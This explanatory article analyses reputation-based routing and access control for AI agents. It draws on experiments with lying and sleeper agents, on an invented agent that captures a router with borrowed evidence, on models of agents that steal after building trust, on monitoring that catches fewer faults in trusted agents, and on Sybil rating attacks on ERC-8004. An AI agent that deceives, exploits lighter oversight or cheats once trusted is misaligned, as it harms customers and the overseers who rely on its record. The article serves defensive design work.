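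RAPS averaged 90.0% over five benchmarks of general knowledge, maths and coding, compared with 88.0% for the best rival system. Li, Zhang and colleagues removed one part at a time on three of the benchmarks. Scores fell by 0.8 to 1.3 points without reputation, and by 1.7 to 2.6 points without the feature that lets agents rewrite their own descriptions as they work. On the general knowledge test, which had 153 questions, removing reputation meant about two fewer correct answers.

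The picture changes completely when some of the agents have instructions to lie.

| Honest and lying agents | Without reputation | With reputation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 86.9% | 88.2% |
| 4 and 1 | 83.7% | 87.6% |
| 3 and 2 | 69.3% | 84.3% |
| 2 and 3 | 33.3% | 83.0% |
| 5 and 5 | 53.6% | 86.3% |

When three of the five agents in a pool are liars, RAPS scores 50 points higher with reputation than without it. Reputation may not account for the whole gain, because removing it apparently also removes the language model that checks each result, and in the earlier experiment with sleeper agents, checking alone blocked most attacks. Testing a version of RAPS that checks results but keeps no history would show how much reputation adds. The liars were also consistent, which makes them easy to identify from their history. Li, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the system has a cold-start problem,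 since every bad agent can do some damage before anyone has evidence against it.

Together with DART, these results suggest that routing tasks by reputation helps little when all the agents are honest and roughly competent. The shop with three decent refund agents might gain one or two correct refunds in a hundred. It would gain far more if one of the three were incompetent or hostile, and in that case a rule for excluding agents may help more than a sophisticated ranking.

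### One score or one for each skill?

Neither DART's reputation nor the RAPS score distinguishes between kinds of work. Suppose the shop has these records for two agents, with every outcome checked:

| | Simple refunds | Disputes | All work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 171 of 180 (95%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 183 of 200 (91.5%) |
| Agent B | 18 of 20 (90%) | 144 of 180 (80%) | 162 of 200 (81%) |

A router that uses the last column sends everything to A, including the disputes, which A gets wrong twice as often as B. B's overall score is low because B has been handling the harder tasks. If B had got all 20 of its simple refunds right, it would have been better than A at both kinds of task, but its overall score would still have been lower, at 82% compared with A's 91.5%.

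Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, study when an agent should have a separate score for each skill. They judge a router by its regret, which is how much competence it gives up by not choosing the best agent for each skill. With K skills,

regret = (1/K) × Σₖ (competence of the best agent at skill k − competence of the chosen agent at skill k)

If the percentages in the table are the agents' true abilities, the router with one global score has a regret of 0 on refunds and 0.20 on disputes, for an average of 0.10. Using separate scores for refunds and disputes reduces the average regret to 0.

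The trouble with separate scores is that they divide the evidence. A has only 20 checked disputes, and with so few the 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 40% to 80%. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, a simulation of a labour market for agents, published in 2025, keeps a reputation for each pair of agent and task and fills gaps with the recent average of all agents on that task. Xia and Wang borrow in the other direction, from the same agent's record in other skills. Their estimate for agent i at skill k is

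Σ W(k, k′) × n(i, k′) × o(i, k′) ÷ Σ W(k, k′) × n(i, k′)

Both sums run over all skills k′. n is the number of checked tasks, o is the average score on them, and W(k, k′) is how much a task in skill k′ counts as evidence about skill k. A skill always counts fully towards itself. The formula gives separate scores if other skills count for nothing and the global score if they count fully. Between these extremes, related skills get a weight β.

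With β = 0.1, A's estimate for disputes is (12 + 17.1) ÷ (20 + 18), or 77%, and B's is 80%, so B still gets the disputes. With β = 0.2, A's estimate rises to 83% and A gets them. This β discounts each refund by 80%, but A has nine times as many refunds as disputes, so the discounted refunds still outnumber the disputes.

Xia and Wang simulated 12 agents with four skills to find out when borrowing helps. It helped when three conditions held at once. The agents had to differ, because otherwise a global score is good enough. Evidence had to be scarce, because an agent with plenty of checked disputes can be judged on those without counting its refunds. And the skills had to be correlated, so that an agent good at one tended to be good at the other. With very different agents and a single checked task per skill, borrowing cut regret from 0.176 to 0.107. With uncorrelated skills, borrowing at a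 fixed rate did slightly worse than not borrowing. Setting each weight according to the measured correlation between the two skills avoided that loss.

Most of the benefit came by β = 0.1, the value they adopted. That value can't suit every case because, as the shop's table shows, the effect of β depends on how unevenly the agent's work is spread.

### Reading the answer from existing logs

Before building any of this, an operator can ask whether separate scores would be worth having. Xia and Wang propose a test that needs only a log of checked outcomes and no new runs. It compares three ways of choosing:

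- one agent for everything, the one with the best overall average
- the best agent for each skill
- the best agent for each individual task, which nobody could know in advance and which serves as a ceiling

The test's rule is to use separate scores if, on a scale from 0 to 1, choosing by skill beats the single agent by at least 0.03 and the ceiling beats the single agent by at least 0.05, and if no agent wins every skill.

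They applied it to published results from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, such as those for payments, music and phone contacts. The 14 agents combined four ways of organising an agent's work with four language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, which are old by now. Each agent had attempted the same 168 tasks. The best single agent had an average score of 0.743, choosing the agent by app gave 0.784, and the ceiling was 0.933. Counting only fully completed tasks, choosing by app raised the success rate from 48.8% to 54.2%. Different agents were best at the phone, payment and music apps.

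The gain is small, and it doesn't come from borrowing, because the test uses plain separate averages. Xia and Wang attribute its small size to fairly similar agents, highly correlated skills and already plentiful evidence. They repeated the test on four other groups of AppWorld tasks.

| Tasks | Checked tasks per agent and app | Correlation between apps | Gain from choosing by app |
|---|---|---|---|
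| All standard tasks | 24 | 0.79 | 0.041 |
| Standard, difficulty 1 | 11.4 | 0.56 | 0.063 |
| Standard, difficulty 2 | 12 | 0.62 | 0.089 |
| Standard, difficulty 3 | 9 | 0.68 | 0.059 |
| Harder separate set | 47.5 | 0.82 | 0.010 |

They conclude that the gain grows as the correlation falls. This makes sense for separate scores, which are most useful when an agent's performance on one app is a poor guide to its performance on another. Borrowing, by contrast, is more useful as the correlation rises.

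The second column suggests that the gain may come from luck. The agents are chosen and scored on the same log, so some win by chance, and chance matters more when there are fewer tasks. If three agents each had a 50% chance of completing any task, the luckiest agent in each app would average about 59% with 24 tasks per app, while the luckiest over all 168 tasks would average about 53%. Using separate scores for each app would then appear to add more than 5 points, as much as the gain in completed tasks that Xia and Wang found, even though those scores would be worthless. Real agents tend to fail on the same hard tasks, which leaves less room for luck, so part of the gain may well be real. The shop could check by choosing the agents on one half of its log and scoring them on the other.

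### When an unproven agent wins the work

Borrowing evidence also creates a security problem. Xia and Wang added an invented agent to the AppWorld records, with a perfect record in one skill and no record in a second, at which it was useless. With β at the recommended 0.1, the router gave it the work in the second skill, and regret rose from 0 to 0.94. (That figure must refer to the second skill alone, since an average over all seven apps couldn't be so high.) Including the agent made the log test wrong too, as its estimate of the value of separate scores for that pair of skills fell from +0.19 to −0.06.

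For most agents, the discount β reduces the weight of borrowed evidence relative to direct evidence. When an agent has only borrowed evidence, β multiplies both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and gives no protection. This can happen without any dishonesty. If the shop buys a new agent that has handled 48 of 50 simple refunds correctly but has never handled a dispute, the formula rates it at 96% for disputes. B, which has settled 144 disputes correctly, is rated at 80% and loses the work to the new agent.

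Verified scores solved Prakash's problem but don't help here, because the borrowed record is true. Limiting how much evidence an agent can build up in the first skill didn't help either, nor did setting the weights by measured correlation, since the two skills were correlated among honest agents. Adding the Beta score's two imaginary outcomes would bring the new agent down to 83% with β = 0.1, still ahead of B.

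The defence that worked is a gate that stops the router from borrowing anything for an agent with no checked tasks in the skill in question. In the experiment, this brought regret back to zero and did not change the rankings of the honest agents.

The gate applies only to agents with no record in the new skill. One checked task opens it, even if the agent did the task badly. A failed task does count against the agent, and Xia and Wang found that this made capturing the router much harder, though still possible. They don't claim that the gate stops a party with many identities. Their whole analysis assumes that software can check each outcome, which is reasonable for a payment but much less so for a summary or a translation, where a customer's rating may be the only evidence of quality.

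The same gate also blocks an honest newcomer. The agent can't get disputes without a record of handling them, so the shop has to supply the first few another way, for instance by letting the agent draft decisions for a clerk to approve. The shop could also require ten checked disputes before it borrows anything, which would make the gate harder to pass and give the clerk more drafts to read.

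## How can reputation-based access reinforce its own errors?

Established agents can get stuck in the same way as a newcomer that can't get disputes because it has never handled one. The shop uses scores to decide which agents work, and only agents that work add to their records. If the shop overrates an agent, it sends that agent more refunds, finance checks some of them, and the mistakes finance finds lower the score. If the shop underrates an agent, it stops sending it refunds. The agent then can't produce evidence that could raise its score, so a low score caused by bad luck can be permanent.

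Earlier decisions determine which cases ever get a verdict, or "label", which researchers call the selective labels problem. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues point out in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) that a hiring algorithm gets feedback only on the people an employer hires, and that the authorities learn whether prisoners reoffend only after releasing them. Permissions create the same gap, because an agent that may send refunds only up to $50 leaves no record of how it would handle a $120 refund.

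### How the better agent can go unused

Suppose agent A gets 90% of refunds right and agent B gets 95% right. Neither has a record, so each starts with a Beta score of 0.5. The router always picks the agent with the higher score, and it happens to try A first.

A's score is above 0.5 exactly when it has more successes than failures. B's score stays at 0.5 while it waits for a task, so B gets one only if A's failures rise to equal its successes.

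A's lead, s − f, is what mathematicians call a random walk. It goes up by one with probability 0.9 and down by one with probability 0.1. Let r be the probability that a lead of one ever shrinks to zero. Either the next refund fails, or it succeeds and A then has to lose two steps, each with probability r:

r = 0.1 + 0.9r²

The solutions are 1 and 1/9. Because the walk drifts upwards, the right one is 1/9. B never gets a task if A's first refund succeeds and A's lead never disappears after that:

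0.9 × (1 − 1/9) = 0.8

The probability is 0.8 (0.9 − 0.1) if B gets the next task as soon as the scores tie, and about 0.89 if A keeps the work during a tie, so 0.8 is the minimum.

If the router chooses the first agent by coin toss, there is at least a 40% chance that the shop never tries its better agent. The shop would see no sign of a problem, because A's score would settle near 0.90, which is accurate, and a longer record would only make it more precise. At 100 refunds a day of $40 each, the shop would lose about $200 a day more with A than with B.

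A short trial doesn't fully solve the problem, because a reliable agent can do badly by chance. Say B gets 20 refunds and 3 of them go wrong. Its score is 18/22, or 0.82, so a router that compares this score with A's 0.90 gives B no more work. But an agent that is right 95% of the time has about an 8% chance of getting 3 or more of 20 refunds wrong.

The shop could instead start every new agent at a high score. It would then try B, but it would also send its whole queue to any untested agent on that agent's first day.

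### Does a lottery help?

Ensign and colleagues studied a less extreme rule than always picking the leader. Their model has one police officer and two neighbourhoods. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for one neighbourhood and black for the other. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour.

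When both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, each one's long-run share of visits is a random draw from a Beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. When the rates differ, even if they are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the neighbourhood with the higher rate.

If the same result is applied to correct refunds instead of crimes, B would eventually get all the work, but this can take a very long time. B's count of correct refunds grows roughly as A's count to the power 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. After a million refunds, that gives B an advantage of only about two to one, which early luck can outweigh. If each agent starts with one ball, A still has about a one-in-three chance of getting most of the work at that point.

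Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with data from Oakland, California. They started one urn with balls representing the 609 and 379 past incidents recorded in the city's two busiest neighbourhoods, and estimated the true rates of drug crime from public health data. By those estimates, the first neighbourhood should have received 56.7% of the visits, but the simulated officer ended up going there every time. Old balls had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, but forgetting old evidence in this way, which helps a score follow a changing agent, did not stop the feedback loop.

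Reports from residents helped because they arrive no matter where the officer goes. When the model gives reports and the officer's own discoveries equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula puts the first neighbourhood's share at about 60%. Customer complaints could help in the same way with the refund agents, but only with those that have work. Complaints are also one-sided, since a fraudster who receives a refund for somebody else's kettle won't complain.

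### Concentration in groups of agents

In groups of language-model agents, a few agents account for much of the activity, although the best measurements of this don't involve access. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (April 2026), Venkatesh and Cui studied groups of 8 to 512 agents working on questions, code and plans. They traced each "claim", an intermediate piece of reasoning, and recorded which agents revised it, disputed it, merged it with others or delegated work from it.

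The busiest 10% of agents accounted for 17% of the activity in groups of 8 and 29% in groups of 512. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone contributes equally and approaches 1 when one agent does everything, rose from 0.20 to 0.39. All the agents in a run used the same model, so differences in ability between models can't explain the unequal activity.

Venkatesh and Cui's explanation is that claims which already have activity attract more. The effect they measured is fairly weak. With GPT-4o-mini, their fitted rule makes a claim with ten times as much past activity only about 1.4 times as likely to attract the next step, whereas in the police urn, ten times as many balls means ten times the chance. The top tenth's share also varied with the layout of the group, from 17% when agents worked in a chain to 32% when they worked around a hub. Venkatesh and Cui compare the shares with perfectly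 equal participation, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

The study shows that early activity can attract later activity among identical agents, but it doesn't measure how much reputation-based access would add to this effect. None of the seven layouts used reputation to restrict what an agent could do. One had agents consult peers with good reputations, but the study's tables don't include a concentration figure for it.

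### Loops in the published rules

The way designers handle idle time, denied requests and monitoring can also make scores diverge. The three loops below are inferences from published rules, and none of the source documents reports measuring them in working agents.

An agent can lose points for having no work, which makes it less likely to get any. Microsoft's decay stops at the floor of the agent's tier, which limits the damage. Docs.rs' *agentmesh 3.2.2*, the documentation for a software package that scores agents, describes much harsher default settings. A new agent starts with 500 points, the minimum to count as trusted, but loses 5% of its score every hour. If it gets no work in its first hour, it falls to 475. A success adds 10 points, so staying at 500 takes two or three successful tasks every hour. If the shop's router gave work only to trusted agents, one idle hour could shut a newcomer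 out permanently.

Denied requests can turn a small loss of access into a large one. AgentCap lowers an agent's trust score by 30% whenever its policy engine denies a request, whatever the reason. Suppose an agent has a score of 0.83, and the shop raises the minimum score for payments from 0.80 to 0.85. The agent keeps trying to make the same payments, and three denials lower its score to 0.58, 0.41 and then 0.28. Although the agent's behaviour hasn't changed, the engine puts it in the sandbox, where it can't earn the score back.

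Ordinary work seems to produce denials. When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap with no attack, it reduced task completion by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. They list missing prerequisites among the reasons for a denial.

AgentCap also logs the exact reason for each denial, so a shop could stop counting denials caused by a low trust score while still counting attempts to pay a suspicious recipient. However, an attacker who repeatedly tries forbidden payments would then stand out less. AWS avoids many such denials by hiding tools that the agent's tier forbids, since an agent is unlikely to call a tool it can't see. A tutorial for Microsoft's toolkit also treats denied requests as a warning sign, but its example sets the threshold at ten. Under Microsoft's calibration guide, the behaviour part of a score resets to 500 out of 1,000 after 30 days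 without an anomaly, so a suspended agent could recover without getting work.

Many designs monitor agents more closely when their scores are low and less closely when their scores are high, so they find a larger share of the faults in low-scoring agents. *AgentReputation* calls for stricter checks after a violation, and AEGIS's *AGP-1 Trust Model & Actor Reputation*, a proposed protocol, says that actors with high trust need less monitoring.

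Suppose two refund agents each get 6% of their refunds wrong. One starts with a slightly lower score, so finance opens every returned box and finds 90% of that agent's mistakes. Finance only glances at the other agent's refunds and finds half the mistakes.

| | Close review | Light review |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 94% | 94% |
| Share of mistakes found | 90% | 50% |
| Recorded success rate | 94.6% | 97% |
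| Passes the 95% bar? | No | Yes |

The first agent fails the test and stays under close review, while the second passes and stays under light review. More refunds will make both wrong estimates more precise without correcting them. The errors also have different consequences. Extra review of the first agent wastes staff time, whereas the second can send $200 refunds without approval when it should have failed the test.

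The gap grows if the score, like Quadri's risk formula, counts faults without dividing by the number of checks. An agent audited five times as often as an equally reliable one will then look about five times as bad. If finance also sends its auditors wherever they have found the most faults, those audits will find more faults and lead to more audits, as in the police urn model.

### Giving unused agents a chance

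The simplest remedy for the lock-in is to reserve some tasks for agents that wouldn't otherwise get them. If the shop sends B 5 of its 100 daily refunds regardless of B's score, B's record will keep growing. DART's random draw already gives less suitable agents some work.

The shop needs roughly 240 checked refunds to tell an agent that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. At five a day, that takes 48 working days and uses half of the 50 checks finance can do each week. If B is right only 70% of the time, a full trial produces 48 more wrong refunds than A would have made, costing $1,920, though the shop would presumably notice and stop well before the end. If B is right 95% of the time, switching to it saves about $200 a day, so the trial soon pays for itself.

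*AgentReputation* suggests several ways to handle the cold start, including larger deposits from new agents, sandboxed tasks and demonstration tasks. It presents these as possibilities to test and says the right balance between protecting customers and admitting newcomers is still unknown. A deposit can compensate a customer for a bad refund, but it gives little evidence of how well the agent will do the job, and it favours operators with money. Sandboxed and demonstration tasks do give such evidence if they resemble the real work.

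AWS's read-only first tier is a safe place to start, but looking up orders correctly is little evidence that an agent will make the right payment. The next tier provides better evidence because the agent can propose high-risk actions, which a human approves or rejects. The shop then learns about the agent's judgement before any money moves, though a clerk must take the time to review each proposal.

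Synthetic test cases can produce evidence even when an agent has no customers. AWS mixes a small share of made-up cases into an agent's traffic and compares its tool calls, including their order, with the expected ones. The shop could write 50 such complaints and give the same ones to A and B, so that both agents face equally hard cases. Because the shop knows the right answers in advance, it doesn't have to wait for returned boxes.

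An agent without permission to use the payment tool would need a fake version of it for the test. Somebody also has to keep writing new test cases, which cover only problems the writer has thought of. It isn't clear whether AWS wants the test results to affect the score. AWS writes that they are kept out of production metrics, but describes a diagram in which they go back to the scoring engine. A shop that wants to fill gaps in its evidence should use the test results but store them separately from real refunds, because a good result doesn't prove that the agent will recognise a new kind of fraud.

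### Checking everyone by the same lottery

To fix unequal monitoring, the shop can audit a random sample of every agent's work at the same rate and check each refund equally closely. The reviewer shouldn't see the agent's score. *AgentReputation* proposes assigning reviewers at random to prevent collusion, which would also make it harder for a reviewer to come to expect good or bad work from a particular agent.

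Auditing all agents at the same rate catches fewer mistakes than concentrating checks on low-scoring agents. Suppose a high-scoring agent handles 400 refunds a week and gets 2% wrong, a low-scoring agent handles 100 and gets 10% wrong, and finance can check 50 refunds a week in total. Randomly checking 10% of each agent's refunds would catch about two errors a week on average, while using all 50 checks on the low-scoring agent would catch about five.

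| How finance uses its 50 checks | High-scoring agent | Low-scoring agent | Mistakes found per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on the low-scoring agent | 10 | 40 | 4.2 |
| Same rate for both | 40 | 10 | 1.8 |
| Half at the same rate, half on the low-scoring agent | 20 | 30 | 3.4 |

The last option is a decent compromise if only the 25 equal-rate checks count towards the scores. It finds most of the mistakes that fully targeted checking would find, and the extra checks don't lower either agent's score. But the low-scoring agent then gets only five counted checks a week, so it would need 40 weeks to collect the 200 that the shop's rule requires.

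Finance could count the targeted checks too, if it corrects for how it selected them. The standard correction gives each mistake a weight of 1 divided by the probability that finance would check that refund. Suppose an agent handles 100 large refunds and 400 small ones. Finance checks every large refund and finds 10 wrong, then checks a random 10% of the small ones and finds 2 wrong. The raw error rate is 12 out of 140, or 8.6%. The corrected estimate is

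(10 ÷ 1 + 2 ÷ 0.1) ÷ 500 = 6%

Ensign and colleagues use a version of this that discards records instead of weighting them. If the officer spends 90% of days in one neighbourhood, the method ignores 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in the other. In the simulated urns, patrols appeared to settle at the correct shares. The researchers also tested the correction on PredPol, a commercial policing system, in 300 simulated runs of a year each. With the correction, PredPol's predictions remained noisy but moved around the correct ratio instead of drifting away.

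The corrected estimate is noisy. In the refund example, one more mistake among the small refunds would raise it from 6% to 8%. The correction also requires the selection probability for every check, which the shop should log next to the verdict. It can't help an agent whose probability of selection is zero, because there are no verdicts to weight. It also can't make up for shallow checks, since it assumes that finance recognises every wrong refund it checks. Ensign and colleagues make the equivalent assumption about police and crime, and warn that their solutions may fail without it.

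### Uncertain is not the same as bad

An agent with no record and an agent that got 10 of 20 refunds right both have a Beta score of 0.50. The 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.97 for the new agent and from 0.30 to 0.70 for the other. A router that compares only scores treats them alike, even though the new agent might be excellent and the other almost certainly isn't.

Decay causes the same confusion when it lowers an idle agent's score. AEGIS uses decay because, according to its code comments, uncertainty grows with inactivity, but its rule lowers trust instead, with a half-life of 180 days. *Deliberative Curation* fits that explanation better because it widens the interval and leaves the average unchanged. The access rule then needs three outcomes instead of two: access for agents with good evidence, refusal for agents with bad evidence, and supervised work or a fresh test for agents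 with too little evidence.

The shop can let an agent pay alone only if the lower end of its interval meets the bar, and use the upper end to decide which agents are worth a trial. Using the lower end for both decisions would make the lock-in worse, because a newcomer's lower end is near zero. This approach takes more staff time, since every agent that returns from a long break needs supervision or testing. It also still shows a high average for an agent that may have become worse while idle, which can mislead anyone who reads only the average.

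### Which tasks can serve as trials

Trials work by letting some tasks fail. If B gets 5% of its refunds wrong, 240 trials will include about 12 mistakes, which at $40 each would cost the kettle shop about $480. The same number of mistakes would cost the jeweller, whose refunds are $4,000 each, about $48,000. If a single failure could bankrupt the company or injure someone, a good average over 240 trials would not make up for it.

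A router that picks trial tasks at random from the whole queue doesn't account for this difference. If one refund in a hundred is for $4,000, an untested agent that gets five refunds a day will handle one of that size about every 20 working days. The shop should pick trial tasks at random only from those whose failure it can afford, such as refunds under $50, and let the agent draft larger refunds for a clerk to approve.

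Drafts don't test everything, because the agent never makes the payment itself and the clerk may overlook a mistake. B might handle $4,000 refunds better than A, and the shop may never find out. The shop will have to accept not knowing for any task where finding out could cost more than the better agent would save.

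## How can agents or their operators manipulate a reputation?

Operators can manipulate a reputation deliberately, whereas the feedback loops described so far need no bad intentions. Suppose the kettle shop hires its refund agent from a public marketplace, where past customers rate the agents and good ratings bring in work. An operator there can supply false evidence, such as good reviews from invented customers. It can also post bad reviews of a rival, or abandon an identity with a bad record and register the same software under a new name. Or it can do honest work for a year and then steal during its largest job yet.

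Patient cheating is hard to spot because every entry in the record is true until the theft. (So was the record of the invented agent that won work through evidence borrowed from another skill.)

The operator usually has the motive to manipulate an agent's reputation, since the operator keeps the money and chooses the agent's name. Deleting an account doesn't harm the language model behind it, so the threat of a bad reputation deters misconduct only if someone who controls the agent cares about losing business.

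### When cheating pays

Suppose an operator makes $10 profit on each dispute its agent settles. Profit from later tasks is worth less to it than profit now, partly because the later tasks may never come. Economists express this with a discount factor. With a factor of 0.95, each task is worth 5% less than the one before it, and the agent's honest future after the current task is worth

10 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.95² + … = 10 × 0.95 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = $190

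If cheating ends the agent's business for good, it pays only when it brings in more than $190 on top of the normal profit, so a $150 theft wouldn't be worth it.

Now suppose the operator can register a new agent that earns $8 per task at once. Cheating then costs it only $2 per task:

(10 − 8) × 0.95 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = $38

The $150 theft is now well worth it. In general, with δ as the discount factor, cheating pays when

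one-off gain > δ × (profit under the old name − profit under the new name) ÷ (1 − δ) + cost of re-entry

This assumes that customers always find out. If they find out only half the time, the $38 deterrent falls to $19.

Friedman and Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) is an early economic treatment of how easily replaced identities make reputation less effective at deterring misconduct. By the formula, to deter the $150 theft, the market would have to pay new agents so little that they made no more than about $2 per task. Honest newcomers, who already struggle to build a record, would be paid just as little. Making entry easier for them also reduces what an agent loses by cheating and starting again.

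An operator that can easily register new identities can also select a lucky record. Suppose it registers ten identical agents, each of which handles 94% of refunds correctly, and each completes 50 checked refunds. There is an 88% chance that at least one gets 49 or 50 right. If one does, the operator can keep it, delete the other nine and use its accurate record to advertise a success rate of at least 98%.

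### When a better record makes cheating more tempting

The calculation above assumes a fixed profit per task, but an agent with a better record gets more work and can therefore steal more money. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this trade-off mathematically. It solves the model with formulas and numerical calculations and doesn't test it on market data.

In their model, an agent has a reputation level and a measure of how much evidence supports it. Together these determine how much money customers entrust to it in each period. If the agent works honestly, it earns a fee, which is a share f of that money, and chooses how much effort to put in. If it cheats, it takes a larger share θ once and then continues from a worse position. When reputations change slowly and there are no deposits, more entrusted money makes cheating more tempting if

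θ > f ÷ (1 − δ)

The right-hand side is what the agent would earn by handling the same dollar honestly forever. Gatta and colleagues' main settings are a 6% fee and a theft of 70%. With a discount factor of 0.95, honest work is worth $1.20 for each dollar entrusted, more than the 70 cents the agent could steal, so a better record makes the agent safer. With a factor of 0.90, honest work is worth 60 cents, less than the agent could steal, so a better record makes it more dangerous.

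Their formula also gives the amount of business at which the agent switches from honesty to stealing. Suppose customers never entrust more than $10,000 per period to any agent, starting again costs $500, and a new identity attracts $100 of business. With the 0.90 factor, the agent stays honest while it handles less than about $4,460 and steals if it handles more. An access rule that gives larger jobs to agents with better scores could take the agent past that amount. Limiting how much any one agent handles, however good its record, could keep it below the threshold.

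A deposit that the agent loses if it cheats can remove the incentive to cheat. In the same example, a deposit of 10% of the money handled is enough if tying up that money costs the operator 3% per period. But deposits make honest business less profitable, and Gatta and colleagues show that honest agents respond by putting in less effort. Effort also falls as an agent's reputation level rises, because an agent near the top has less to gain from another good review.

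They also compare an agent that has to start again after cheating with one that keeps its name and part of its record. The second is generally more tempted to cheat, because it loses less. The earlier warning about new identities applies only when starting again is nearly as good as carrying on. If the operator can choose between the two, it will pick whichever option loses it less, so a market has to make sure cheating leads to a large loss either way.

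The kettle shop's own score barely drops after a theft. With 196 refunds right and 4 wrong, the agent's Beta score is 97.5%. If it then steals a $200 refund and the shop records that as one more mistake, the score falls to 97.0% and the agent keeps its access, so the shop needs a separate rule for proven theft.

The model leaves out cheating that goes unnoticed and unpenalized, and operators who hold several identities at once, both of which would matter in practice. Its formula for the switching point also becomes inaccurate when each new outcome has a large effect on the reputation.

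### Ratings on three blockchains

ERC-8004, the proposed Ethereum standard for agents, gives each agent a public identity and lets almost anyone rate it. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the standard's launch to 13 May 2026. By then the standard had about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 ratings.

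The registry blocks an agent's owner or authorised operator from rating the agent, but it checks only the account's address. An owner can therefore submit ratings from other accounts, and an owner with a hundred accounts counts as a hundred reviewers. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party uses many identities to distort a system that counts them.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
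| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The last row shows what happened when Xiong and colleagues deleted all ratings from flagged reviewers. On Base, nearly seven in eight rated agents had no ratings left to calculate a score from. Many of them weren't usable agents to begin with. About 41% of the rated agents on Base had no link to a file describing them, so it is hard to see what the reviewers were rating.

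Reviewers don't have to show that they ever hired the agent. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came without a reference to a payment or a task. A rating costs only a transaction fee, with a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. To raise an average of m over n ratings to a target τ, an attacker needs

k = n × (τ − m) ÷ (100 − τ)

ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with four ratings averaging 88 needs only one to reach 90. One was also enough for the median agent on each blockchain, among ratings that use a scale of 0 to 100.

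Ratings have no practical upper or lower limit. The registry accepts values up to 10³⁸ in either direction, because developers also use the field for things like revenue and response times. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its plain average to zero.

ERC-8004's designers expect users to choose which reviewers to count, and other services to do the more sophisticated scoring. They never meant anyone to rely on that plain average. Xiong and colleagues reply that the reviewer-reputation services this approach requires don't exist yet. They recommend fixed scales, proof of a real transaction, a limit on each reviewer's or funder's influence, and a median or trimmed average instead of the mean. A median stops one absurd value from moving the score. But it wouldn't help much on Base or BNB Smart Chain, where flagged reviewers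 wrote more than 90% of the ratings and would therefore usually determine the median too.

The study doesn't show that anyone lost money by trusting a false score. The sums at stake are also small so far. Among agents on Base to which the researchers could attribute payments, the median had received 70 cents, which is still 259 times the cost of a rating.

### How the study flagged reviewers

A new blockchain account usually needs currency to pay fees, so somebody has to send it some. Xiong and colleagues identified the account that first funded each reviewer, traced these links back, and flagged reviewers whose funding had a common origin, including reviewers on different blockchains.

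Reviewers may share a funder without coordinating. For example, two strangers who buy currency from the same exchange may both receive it from the exchange's account. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) as funders, but they don't say whether they excluded exchanges, and they don't estimate how many independent reviewers their method flags by mistake. Coordinated accounts may also have an honest purpose. A company that uses several accounts to check whether agents are online would look much like a group of fraudulent reviewers.

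The method can also miss real attacks, because an operator can fund each account from a different source or through a smart contract. In one case on Base, a single operator used a contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the accounts never made another transaction. This looks like a Sybil attack, but the rule about smart contracts apparently excludes these accounts from the 90.6%.

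The study's check on payments is also hard to interpret. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings that cited a payment and the same share of those that cited no payment or task. Xiong and colleagues conclude that citing a payment doesn't indicate whether a rating is genuine, since reviewers can write anything in that field. But 669 of the ratings on Base cite a payment number that matches a real payment, nearly always made through one escrow service. Some flagged reviewers may therefore be real customers, or operators may be paying their own agents. We'd also expect equal rates if the method flags nearly everyone on Base.

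The evidence of coordination is much stronger for the largest groups, because their behaviour also suggests it. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, and 73% of those ratings were exactly 70. This group produced about three-quarters of all ratings on that blockchain. The percentages for reviewers are less certain, especially on BNB Smart Chain, where 59.2% is 45 of 76 accounts.

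### Damaging a rival's record

An attacker can use the same cheap ratings to lower another agent's score. Even if the registry limited ratings to between 0 and 100, 171 zeros would pull the most-rated agent's average below 90. Submitting them would cost about 46 cents at Base's median fee. The attacker wouldn't need many accounts, since one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.

It isn't clear how often this happens. Among Ethereum agents rated by both flagged and unflagged reviewers, the flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points. The increase was nearly 16 points for agents that had a valid description and offered a service. This is consistent with operators promoting agents that customers might hire.

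On BNB Smart Chain, flagged ratings had lowered the typical score by 9 points. One large group gave out thousands of 70s, which lower the average of any agent whose other reviewers gave it 80 or 90. This may explain the drop without sabotage, but it is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether a 70 was malicious or automatic.

### Rating agents by who pays them

Posting a false review costs only a small fee. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose basing reputation on payments instead of reviews. They did the research at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar used for most of the payments they studied. They argue that voluntary ratings are too rare to be useful, citing fewer than 4,000 on ERC-8004, but Xiong and colleagues counted about 155,000. A better argument against using those ratings is their suspicious origin.

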